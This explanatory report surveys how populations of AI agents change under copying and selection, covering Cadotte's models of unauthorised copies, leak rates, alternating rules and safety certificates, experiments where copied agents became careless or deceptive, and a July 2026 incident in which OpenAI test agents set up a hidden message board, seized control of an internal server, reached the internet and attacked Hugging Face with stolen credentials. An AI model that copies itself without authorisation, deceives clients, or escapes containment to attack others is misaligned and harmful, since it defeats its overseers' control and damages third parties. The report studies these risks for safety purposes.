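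A routine audit could easily miss the growth in unauthorised copies if it reports only their percentage. They make up about 1% of all agents in both generation 10 and generation 20, while their number rises from 58 to 3,325.

Even if the population is held at 100, one new unauthorised copy still appears each generation. If each one does some damage for as long as it runs, the total damage keeps rising. Cadotte shows that the lifetime damage stays finite only if the total number of new unauthorised copies does. Making new copies rarer over time may not be enough. If their number falls each generation as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the number present goes to zero, but the lifetime damage still grows without limit.

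Each new lineage might change in a way that lets it multiply, even if it would otherwise die out, so the risk grows with the number of lineages that start. Cadotte cites models of diseases that keep spilling over into a new host, where each short chain of infection might produce a variant that spreads by itself. In the growing example, about 6,650 unauthorised lineages start within 20 generations. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of acquiring a change that let it multiply, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly a half. If the permitted population were held at 100, only 20 lineages would start, and the chance would be 0.2%.

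The model sets no limit on the number of agents, which is its least realistic feature. By generation 20 the firm would be running over 330,000 permitted agents, about eleven times the number Anthropic counted on its main internal platform. A shortage of money or servers would eventually stop the growth, but only after the unauthorised population had grown along with the permitted one.

### When the leakier agents multiply faster

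In the source-sink model every permitted agent leaks at the same rate. Real agents would differ, and the ones that leak more might also leave more successors. Cadotte handles this with a version of the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology named after George Price. Let $r$ be the share of an agent type's successors that break the copying rule, and $w$ the average number of successors that an agent of that type leaves. In the next generation, the share of rule-breakers in the whole population is

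$$\text{next share} = \text{mean}(r) + \frac{\text{Cov}(w,r)}{\text{mean}(w)}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(w,r)$, measures whether $w$ and $r$ rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

Suppose the firm has two equally common types of agent. Careful agents leave one successor each, and 1% of those successors break the rule. Hasty agents leave two each, and 5% of those break it. The plain average of the two rates is 3%. The covariance between the number of successors and the rule-breaking rate is 0.055 − 0.045 = 0.01. Dividing it by the mean of 1.5 successors adds about 0.67 percentage points, so the actual share is 3.7%. A direct count gives the same answer: a hundred careful agents leave 100 successors with one rule-breaker among them, a hundred hasty agents leave 200 with ten, and 11 out of 300 is 3.7%. If careful agents left two successors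 and hasty agents left one, the share would be 2.3%.

The gap is small after one generation, but it grows if successors keep their parent's type. In Cadotte's example, a population starts with nine agents that leak on 1% of copying attempts and one that leaks on 51%. The safety limit is an average leak rate of 11%. Each agent of the leakier type leaves twice as many successors as an agent of the other type.

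| Generation | Low-leak agents | High-leak agents | Average leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 16.4% |

The population passes twice and then fails, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If the firm allows ten copying attempts per generation for eight generations, it should expect about 22 unauthorised copies, compared with about five if all agents reproduced at the same rate.

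The result in this example doesn't depend on the size of the rates. An agent that leaks on half its attempts would hardly pass a check, but if all three rates are divided by 100, the population still breaks its limit in the same generation. The leaky type then fails about once in 200 attempts, and a test of 50 attempts would miss it more than three-quarters of the time.

In the same model, Cadotte considers a monitor that halves the reproduction of the low-leak type but misses the high-leak type. If the removed agents' places stay empty, there are fewer copying attempts, and the expected number of unauthorised copies over eight generations falls slightly, from 4.8 to 4.3. If the firm keeps the number of attempts at ten per generation, the surviving types share them, and the expected number rises to 22. So the monitor can increase unauthorised copying if a scheduler refills every vacancy from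 the surviving agents.

These forecasts treat the shares as exact, which works better for large populations than for small ones. In a population of two, with one agent of each type, the leaky type has an 80% chance of eventually taking over, but the simple forecast puts that chance at 100%.

### Two lineages that decline alone and grow together

So far no lineage has affected how well another one copies itself. But one lineage might hold credentials that a second needs, while the second has spare computing power or storage. Cadotte gives each of two such lineages the same growth factor, which depends on the abundance $x$ of its partner:

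$$m(x) = 0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x}$$

Abundance is in arbitrary units, and one unit could stand for a few hundred agents. A lineage on its own has $x=0$ and loses a quarter of its members each generation, so about 1% of it remains after 15 generations. When both lineages start at one unit, each grows by a factor of 1.125 in the first generation. This growth raises the factor further, and after 15 generations they have grown from a combined 2 units to about 128.

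Each lineage breaks even when its partner's abundance is 0.5. Two lineages shrink toward zero if both start at 0.49 and grow rapidly if both start at 0.51. When they start at different sizes, their total predicts the outcome poorly. A pair that starts at 2 and 0.1 has almost vanished by generation 60. A pair that starts at 1 and 0.25 has a smaller total, but it shrinks for only seven generations and then grows to nearly 350,000 units by generation 60. If each generation took a day, an evaluator who watched the second pair for its first week would report a decline.

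Cadotte also simulated the process with individual agents and random events, starting with 256 agents in each lineage. A lineage on its own fell to an average of about eight agents after 12 generations and did not grow in any of 32 runs. Together, the two lineages averaged about 5,000 agents each, and both grew in all 32 runs. When he kept the lineages together but switched off the help, they declined again, so the growth came from the help and not from the larger starting population. These results confirm that the effect persists under random variation, but they are not evidence that real agents would trade credentials for computing power, because Cadotte wrote the exchange into the rules.

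Testing every combination would soon become impractical, since a firm with 100 lineages has 4,950 pairs to test before it considers groups of three. Capping the size of each lineage may require less testing. In this model, if neither lineage exceeds a quarter of a unit, both lose at least a tenth of their members every generation, so the firm doesn't need to run the pair at every possible size.

### Two rules that fail in alternation

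Operators change the rules while agents are running, for example by patching a defence, switching to a maintenance mode or moving work to another platform. A firm might check that the population shrinks under each set of rules and conclude that it can switch between them freely.

In Cadotte's counterexample, the agents are in two pools. Under rule A, each agent in pool 2 leaves two successors in pool 1, and agents in pool 1 can't copy themselves. Rule B is the reverse. If the firm keeps either rule in force, the population dies out within two generations, because every successor lands in the pool where copying is impossible. But if one agent starts in pool 2 and the firm alternates the rules every generation, beginning with A, the agent leaves two successors in pool 1, and under rule B those two leave four in pool 2. The population doubles every generation and passes a trillion after 40,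 because each new rule allows copying in the pool where the successors have just landed.

A real system would be less tidy, but the problem remains if every agent can leave a few successors in either pool under both rules. Each rule alone still shrinks the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, and strict alternation still doubles it. Other schedules also fail, since 58 of the 256 ways to order the two rules over eight generations produce growth if the firm repeats them.

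Suppose the firm starts with two weaker rules, each of which shrinks both pools by 10% per generation. Alternating them is harmless. If the firm then replaces them with the two rules that shrink the population by 45%, each new rule passes its own test by a wider margin, but alternating them makes the population double.

Cadotte offers two remedies. For the softer version, he proves that the population always shrinks eventually if the firm keeps each rule in force for at least two generations before changing it. The more general remedy is for the firm to give each class of agent a fixed weight, the same under every rule, and check that every permitted rule reduces the weighted total. If so, the total falls whatever order the firm uses the rules in. In the two-pool example, no choice of weights passes this check.

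### What the certificate guarantees

Cadotte calls a proof of this kind a certificate: if certain conditions hold, so does a stated limit. His main one limits the expected burden $B$ over a whole run, where burden is whatever cost the operator has chosen to count, such as hours spent on quarantining escaped copies:

$$\mathbb{E}[B] \le b_0 + \frac{\epsilon d}{1-q}\left(\mathbb{E}[W_0] + \sum_t s_t\right)$$

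Here $W_0$ is the weighted number of permitted agents at the start, and $s_t$ is the most that the operator admits from outside in generation $t$. Under every permitted rule, reproduction multiplies the weighted number by at most $q$, which must be below 1. Each copying attempt has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of producing an unauthorised copy, which counts as an escape. Each escape adds at most $d$ to the burden, and $b_0$ is the burden if nothing escapes. The bracket divided by $(1-q)$ is an upper bound on the number of copying attempts if the expected number of attempts in each generation is no larger than the expected weighted population.

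His worked example has 100 coding agents in two pools. Each makes one copying attempt and then leaves, with at most a 75% chance of placing a permitted successor in the other pool. The expected number of attempts is therefore at most 100 + 75 + 56 + … = 400. An attempt in pool 1 has a 1% chance of escaping, and each escape requires four units of quarantine work. An attempt in pool 2 has a 5% chance of escaping, and each escape requires one unit. The expected quarantine work per attempt is thus 0.04 units in pool 1 and 0.05 in pool 2, so the expected total is at most 400 × 0.05 = 20 units. If the firm checked each rule separately, it would get a limit of 8.75 units, but alternating the rules can produce an expected 18.3. The limit of 20 holds even if the scheduler chooses its rule based on earlier events.

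A limit on the expected burden applies to the average, so a single run can exceed it. An expected burden of 20 units guarantees only that the chance of reaching 100 units is at most 20%.

The bigger restriction is that a lifetime limit applies only to a permitted population that shrinks towards zero. It doesn't cover the growing source in the first model, or any firm that wants to keep 100 agents working indefinitely. In the two-pool example, admitting even one new agent every generation makes the expected burden rise forever. An operator can still calculate a limit for a fixed period. If 100 permanent agents each leak at most 0.01 copies per generation, they produce no more than 20 expected escapes in 20 generations, and no more than 1,000 in 1,000 generations. The certificate therefore suits a job that ends, such as moving a payroll system, much better than a permanent service.

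To use it at all, a developer would have to establish several facts about the deployment:

- every route by which an agent can start a successor, including routes that stolen credentials or leaked weights would open
- the highest chance of escape at each attempt, whatever has happened before it
- everything that a successor inherits, and which inherited changes could alter the copying rules themselves
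- which rules the operator can switch between, and in what order
- how much burden an escape can add once copies interact

The chance of escape may be the hardest to establish, because even a long test with no escapes cannot rule out a low escape rate, and the result applies only to agents like those tested.

An agent's later descendants may follow different copying rules from the agent that was tested. Cadotte gives an example in which the deployed copying rule is safe, and so is the only rule that one inherited change can produce. A second change, possible only after the first, lets a permitted agent produce an unauthorised one. A developer that tests the original and all its immediate variants would approve this system. To prevent this, the developer has to show that no sequence of inherited changes can let a permitted agent produce an unauthorised one. That is more realistic if agents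 cannot edit the mechanism that enforces the restriction.

Cadotte accepts that nobody yet knows how to check these conditions for real agents at scale. He also says current AI systems generally have only some of the features his framework assumes. The closest experiment he describes is Anthropic's contained test of replication, in which successors inherited and revised their parents' working notes and performance improved over generations. The test did not show that inherited differences affected how many descendants each lineage left.

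Even a valid certificate would cover only copying. Cadotte describes a model with no unauthorised copies, in which permitted agents still make people slightly worse off every generation until their situation becomes unacceptable.

### The "Simpson's paradox of safety"

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that competition can make a population of agents evolve towards unsafe behaviour even while every agent meets its safety requirements. They call this a "Simpson's paradox of safety" in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of threats to agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or code. They reason that safety checks take time and reject some profitable actions, so competition rewards avoiding them, even if no agent explicitly lowers its own standards.

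In statistics, Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in pooled data differs from the trends within the groups that make it up (Lerman, 2017, *Computational Social Scientist Beware*). Cadotte's model of high-leak and low-leak agents would show the paradox if, by generation 2, the developer had also fixed a bug and cut both types' leak rates by a fifth. Both types would then be safer than at the start, but the average leak rate would still have risen from 6% to 13% because the leaky type had become so much more common. Lin and colleagues use the name only as an analogy and do not compare pooled and within-group trends.

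They support their claim with the analogy and a citation rather than data of their own, and they list safety guarantees for whole populations as future work. They also calculate that a 1% loss of safety per generation would compound to a 40% loss after 50 generations, but the 1% is an assumption. This calculation also describes a different process from Cadotte's, in which the agents stay the same and only their numbers change.

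The survey includes experiments on a related problem. Lin and colleagues ran 40 attack scenarios, three times each, against two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes automatically turns its conversations into reusable skills, and all 40 attacks survived as saved skills. OpenClaw blocked all 40 by asking the user to approve each new capability. The Hermes result is good evidence that an agent can store an attack in a form its successors would inherit. But none of the scenarios had agents competing to be copied, so the experiments did not test the paradox.

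*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar argument without claiming to prove it. It is a manifesto for studying how interactions between agents produce group behaviour. In one of its examples, a population spreads a false belief even though no member would have spread misinformation on its own.

Some experiments support the weaker claim that we can't predict how a group will behave by testing its agents individually. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) kept the agents, their objectives and their task the same and changed only the rule about who bears the consequences. In groups running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a rule that put the same risk on everyone made the agents 63 percentage points more cooperative than a reference standard. A regressive rule that singled out identifiable agents made them 44 points more exploitative. The researchers chose this model because it reacted most strongly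 to the rules, and several of the patterns reversed in other models, so these effect sizes are specific to it.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied four agents sharing a resource that could serve only two at a time. Agents that each decided by coin flip whether to use it would overload it 31% of the time. Small models overloaded it in 54% of cases and larger ones in 73%, possibly because the larger models reasoned alike and so made the same choice at the same time. The comparison between sizes is weak because it comes from 43 runs that varied several factors at once and used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither study tested selection, which would require copying the agents that did well and observing their successors.

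## What happens when successful language-model agents are copied?

Several research groups have simulated this by letting language-model agents earn money or points, copying the high earners, and recording how the population's behaviour changed. In the most carefully controlled simulation, from October 2026, populations under one payment rule ended up getting nine answers in ten wrong, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers and no agent knew the rule.

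### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. To create these prompts, the researchers had the same model rewrite a two-sentence prompt 20 times "with variation". In each round, all 20 agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They had no calculator, and the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the reply.

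Each agent started with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. What it could lose depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the length of the reply made no difference.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token in the reply cost one unit. A token is a word or part of a word, and model providers usually charge by the token.

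When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers also ran a neutral version without money, in which the program deleted two agents at random each round and chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite for the replacements. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

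Most of the original agents in both markets were likely to go bankrupt. An agent in the accuracy market has to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the original agents were right 37% of the time. An agent in the token market has to answer in 100 tokens or fewer, and they used about 310. At those rates, an average agent in either market would run out of money in about five rounds.

| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
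|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral version's rise from 38% to 67% may be chance, since nothing there favoured accurate agents. After a correction for the paper's 12 comparisons, the p-value is 0.117, above the usual 0.05 significance threshold. But it was 0.039 before the correction, and ten runs are not many. Another possibility is that a model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add instructions about care and method, which would raise accuracy without any selection. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

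Such a bias would have raised accuracy in the accuracy market, so selection may not account for the whole 57-point rise there. The accuracy market still finished 27 points above the neutral version, a significant difference. It also had only about 19 prompt rewrites per run after the start, compared with about 50 in the neutral version, so rewriting alone probably contributed less there. The token market result is firmer because accuracy fell even though any effect of rewriting would have raised it, and the population finished 57 points below the neutral one.

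### Why cheap agents were bad at arithmetic

Biologists call two traits correlated when they change together under selection because they share an underlying cause. Across the experiment's 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral version, so it comes from the model rather than the markets.

Language models are much better at long calculations when they write out the steps, and a prompt that shortens the reply tends to remove those steps. When a wordy agent went bankrupt in the token market, the population usually lost one of its more accurate members. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy covaried negatively with the number of successors, even though no payment depended on accuracy.

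This link between brevity and error depends on the task. With a calculator, the agents could have been both brief and right, and the token market would probably not have made them worse. To predict what a payment rule will do, a developer needs to know which traits go together in a particular model doing a particular job. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a well-known pair of traits. They expect other pairs to be harder to foresee, and cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways.

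The agents could not have planned their adaptation. They had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts had been told about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy. Some prompts happened to produce shorter replies, and the agents with those prompts stayed solvent long enough to become parents. By the final rounds, prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

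A monitor that searched these agents' reasoning for signs of scheming would have found nothing, because no agent was scheming. Reading the prompts would have been more useful, since an instruction not to show reasoning is easy to notice. The same change might be much harder to notice in an agent that inherits a long memory file or a large body of code.

The experiment also bears on the dispute over domestication. People wrote the payment rules and controlled the program that decided which agents to copy, so this was a breeder scenario in Müller and colleagues' sense. A trait that nobody had asked for spread despite this control over reproduction. The silent calculators resemble the selfish agents that Hendrycks predicted because they collected their fee and gave little in return, although they were not pursuing any interest of their own.

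### Eight populations with one ancestor each

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single agent among the original 20. This did not happen in any neutral run. On average, 1.3 founding lineages survived to the end in the token market, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the neutral version.

The token market and the neutral version both replaced about two agents per round, so the gap between them comes from which agents disappeared and which became parents. An agent that always answered in under 100 tokens could never go bankrupt, while a typical founder lasted about five rounds. New agents came only from the five most profitable survivors. Once a single lineage held all five places, it supplied every new agent for as long as it kept them, and the other lineages died out as their members went bankrupt. The accuracy market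 replaced fewer than half as many agents, which left more founding lineages in place.

This is a problem for a developer who tests agents before deployment. If the developer had tested all 20 original prompts, 19 of the tests in those eight runs would have covered agents with no living descendants by round 25. The other would have covered an ancestor whose prompt the model had since rewritten, perhaps several times. The final population would also be more likely to share weaknesses, since all its members had inherited their instructions from one ancestor.

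### Would a real customer keep paying?

The token market works only because its imaginary customer pays for every answer and never checks one. A customer who received wrong answers nine times out of ten would normally leave. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that badly performing agents are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but point out that in some fields people can't verify it or don't bother. Arithmetic is about the easiest work to check, and a customer would find it much harder to tell whether a legal summary had left something out or whether a coding agent had considered an unusual case.

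None of the three versions charged agents for both errors and tokens, although a sensible customer would. By a rough estimate from the published averages, an agent with 94% accuracy and 443 tokens per answer would lose about 30 units a round in fines and 443 in token charges, so it would need a fee of about 473 to break even. At that fee, an agent with 10% accuracy and 160 tokens per answer would lose 137 units a round and soon go bankrupt. Charging for both could therefore favour accurate agents, but only with a fee much higher than the original 100, at which both kinds of agent would go bankrupt.

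*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market in which payment follows useful results. Agents with different roles work on a problem together, and those that contribute to a success accumulate wealth, survive longer and are more likely to produce mutated descendants. In one run, the agents that carried out the work had the longest line of descent, while planners and literature searchers left relatively few descendants. The population evolved towards solving more tasks. A single run is weak evidence about which roles a market will favour, but it shows that copying high earners doesn't always make a population worse.

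Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. They deliberately kept agents from trading, negotiating or exchanging messages, which rules out strategy and collusion as explanations. The token market had also not settled when the experiment stopped. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent still lost 60 units in round 25, so more bankruptcies would have followed.

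### Earlier evidence that cooperation can evolve

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether copying could make agents more generous. They used the donor game, in which players meet in random pairs and one decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own money while others donate.

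Each population had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. No pair met twice, so an agent could not repay a favour directly. Donors saw how generous the recipient had recently been, and how generous its earlier partner had been, up to three steps back. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote modified strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

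Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not rise reliably with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and cooperation eventually collapsed in several promising runs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, average wealth fell slightly in all five runs. All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows that the effect of copying successful agents depends on which model they run on.

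Cooperation among Claude agents failed to develop in two of the five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes call it reliable. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources in those two runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs some minimum of early generosity to avoid mutual stinginess. That is plausible, but with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the two failed runs would have had the least generous starts even if early generosity had no effect.

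When donors could punish a recipient by spending their own resources to take away some of the recipient's, the Claude populations became richer and the Gemini populations became much poorer. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini agents punished in 14%. A way to enforce good behaviour can therefore do harm if agents use it too freely.

It is unclear how much of the rise in generosity among Claude agents came from selection. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so rewriting the strategies may have made the population more generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate this effect from selection because they ran no version with random survival. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral version partly to deal with this problem. Vallinder and Hughes's agents also knew that only the best-performing half would survive,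 so some may have been adapting on purpose.

### When users copy their neighbours' agents

In practice, agents may spread because people notice that someone else's assistant does better and switch to the same setup. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 such users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each user started with one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a collective or a selfish attitude.

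The models did not play the games live. The researchers had each model write strategies in plain language and then turn them into short programs, 9,216 in all. A collective program might contribute to a shared fund as long as half the other players do. The users' programs then met in groups of either four or 64 and played one of three games for 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, players may contribute to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among everyone.
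- In the collective risk game, everybody receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes, and nobody does otherwise.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

After each set of games, every user compares results with one randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. The probability that user $i$ copies user $j$ is

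$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. The main experiment uses $\beta=1$, so payoffs influence the choice only weakly. A user with the worst possible payoff copies one with the best 73% of the time, and the reverse happens 27% of the time. Even this mild preference had a large effect over 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

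| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If users copied without regard to payoffs, about half of them should have the collective attitude on average, because the simulation otherwise treats the attitudes alike. In groups of 64, copying based on payoffs pushed the collective share far below half in every game.

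Group size matters in the public goods game because a contributor's own return shrinks as the group grows. A player who contributes one unit to a group of four gets half a unit back and loses the other half. In a group of 64, the same player gets back about 0.03 and loses nearly the whole unit. Cooperators also have a better chance of being grouped mostly with each other when groups are small. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and these groups can earn enough for others to imitate them. A group of 64 with no selfish member would practically never occur.

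Strategies with the same label, "selfish" or "collective", differ greatly between models. In the common pool game with groups of four, 41% of users ended up with selfish Gemini agents, yet total welfare was 91% of the possible range, because Gemini's selfish strategies were restrained enough to sustain the resource. In groups of 64, welfare reached only 50% even when every agent used one of Gemini's collective strategies, so a developer who tested only small groups would have missed the problem.

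Willis and colleagues tested whether their modelling choices affected the results. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four changed little. Stronger selection generally left fewer collective users, and larger groups remained riskier. But the simulated users see each other's payoffs, care only about payoffs and can switch agents freely, and their agents cannot communicate or recognise one another. The results show where imitation would lead under those conditions. Contracts, reputations or the effort of switching could stop a real population from reaching the same outcome.

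Users in this simulation copy only a model and an attitude, and each imitator then receives a different program from the existing pool. Selection can therefore change the proportions of six fixed types, but it cannot refine a successful strategy or produce one that no model had written at the start.

### Survival and mate choice

A harsh environment can change how agents treat each other even if they inherit nothing. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small grid world where they could gather food, trade, attack or move. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died when it ran out. Pasichnyk reports that the agents traded most under moderate stress, which matches the psychological law in the title that performance is best at that level.

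| Food cost per turn | Completed trades | Length of game in turns | Trades per turn | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.2 | 76 and 85 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 | 63 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 | 39 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 19 |

Trades peaked at a cost of 5, but they declined after that partly because the games were shorter. At a cost of 7, the game ended after 20 turns because nearly all the agents had died. Until then, they made 0.4 trades per turn, close to the peak rate, even though fewer agents were alive. Each cost above 2 was also tested in only one run, so the peak itself could be due to chance.

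Pasichnyk then ran one game in which food was easy to get but agents competed to reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", who could accept or refuse. The agents made 17 attempts to reproduce, had three offspring and never attacked each other, while agents in a survival game where food was equally easy to get made 76 attacks. However, the mate-choice game also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions, which may explain some of the difference. Pasichnyk reports that mate choice produced communication that was absent under survival pressure, but agents in the survival games had no action for sending messages.

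These simulations contain very little selection among copies. The offspring inherited a blend of their parents' numerical attributes, such as strength and speed, with random changes. Three births are too few to show a trend, and no strategy passed from one game to the next. The simulations tentatively suggest that a change in what agents compete for can alter their behaviour immediately, before any have left descendants.

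### Competition without copying

Two other experiments often come up in discussions of how AI agents evolve because competition made their models less honest, but neither involves selection among copies of agents. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction as Hammond and colleagues between how one model develops in training and selection among trained models.

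In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to produce more like it. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. This resembles selection because it discarded the losing texts, but in each case it changed the weights of a single model rather than choosing among several.

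The trained models usually won more often, but their rate of false or harmful statements also rose in nine of ten comparisons. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. That model won about 57.5% of contests against its untrained version. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

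The trade-off did not appear in every case. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% when the model was trained on the audience's comments as well as its choices, even though the posts became more popular. When Qwen was trained on choices alone, its sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal was not limited to simulated customers.

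In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote their own instructions while their weights stayed fixed. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile listing its true skills, costs and delivery time. A client agent chose between them based on their claims. Afterwards, one bidder reflected on the session and revised its instructions. Another model, which could see the private profiles, counted the false claims.

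When the instructions did not mention deception, six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. But the models had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 98% of the single-proposal baseline sessions, with or without permission to deceive, so the experiment shows deception becoming more frequent rather than honest models starting to deceive.

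The win rates are also hard to interpret. Before the rewrite, the published rates for the two bidders add up to no more than 16%, although the client was instructed to pick one of them. In a smaller test with ten contracts, even Gemini agents advised not to lie won every time, although they still made false claims. The advantage of deception was clearer when agents took their revised instructions to nine new contracts. Gemini and Qwen agents advised to deceive won all of them, while Qwen agents advised to be honest won 67%.

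Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. To test that, they would have needed to introduce a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and copy the successful agents over several generations. Their agents revised their instructions only once, and the researchers did not copy the successful ones. The result matters for selection mainly because a firm that used its most successful bidder as the template for new agents would probably be copying a deceptive one from the first generation.

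### Short runs and fixed strategies

In every experiment that copied successful agents, the population's behaviour depended heavily on the surrounding rules. The same model became careful or careless depending on what cost it money, and strategies that sustained a shared resource in groups of four ruined it in groups of 64. These effects appeared quickly, within 25 rounds in one case and ten generations in another.

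The experiments have not combined long runs with new variation. Pilgrim and colleagues, and Vallinder and Hughes, let agents inherit modified instructions, but only in short runs. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations, but with a fixed set of strategies. So it is unknown whether small inherited changes in language-model agents would keep accumulating over hundreds of generations or whether the populations would soon stop changing.

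None of these studies followed selection over a long period in a real market, where customers can complain, competitors can undercut, and a firm can replace the underlying model overnight. Spore.fun, the live system in which agents hold cryptocurrency and breed successors, comes closer because its agents face real prices. Its descendants' behaviour has diverged, but lineages also diverge by chance, so divergence alone does not establish selection.

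## What did the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident do as a group?

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned, unlike in the copying experiments, where researchers decided which agents would meet and what they could do to each other. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

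Two long reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report is the better source on dates, systems and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flag it.

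### From a note to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server, Artifactory. They all used this server, so they could see traces of each other's activity, and some began leaving messages there.

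Agents had done this before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found the note and replied with their own requests. By the end of June, agents had reached the internet through the server and taken administrator control of it. Their traffic crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI's repairs deleted the messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

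| Date in July | Events |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
| 9 | Agents confirm a way to produce the flag for any task, and one of them starts assigning work to others |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers in the early morning and run their own commands there by the afternoon |
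| 12 | Many agents stop at about 01:30, while others go further into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they begin stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and disables the board |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
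| 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research model behind most of the activity, along with related models |

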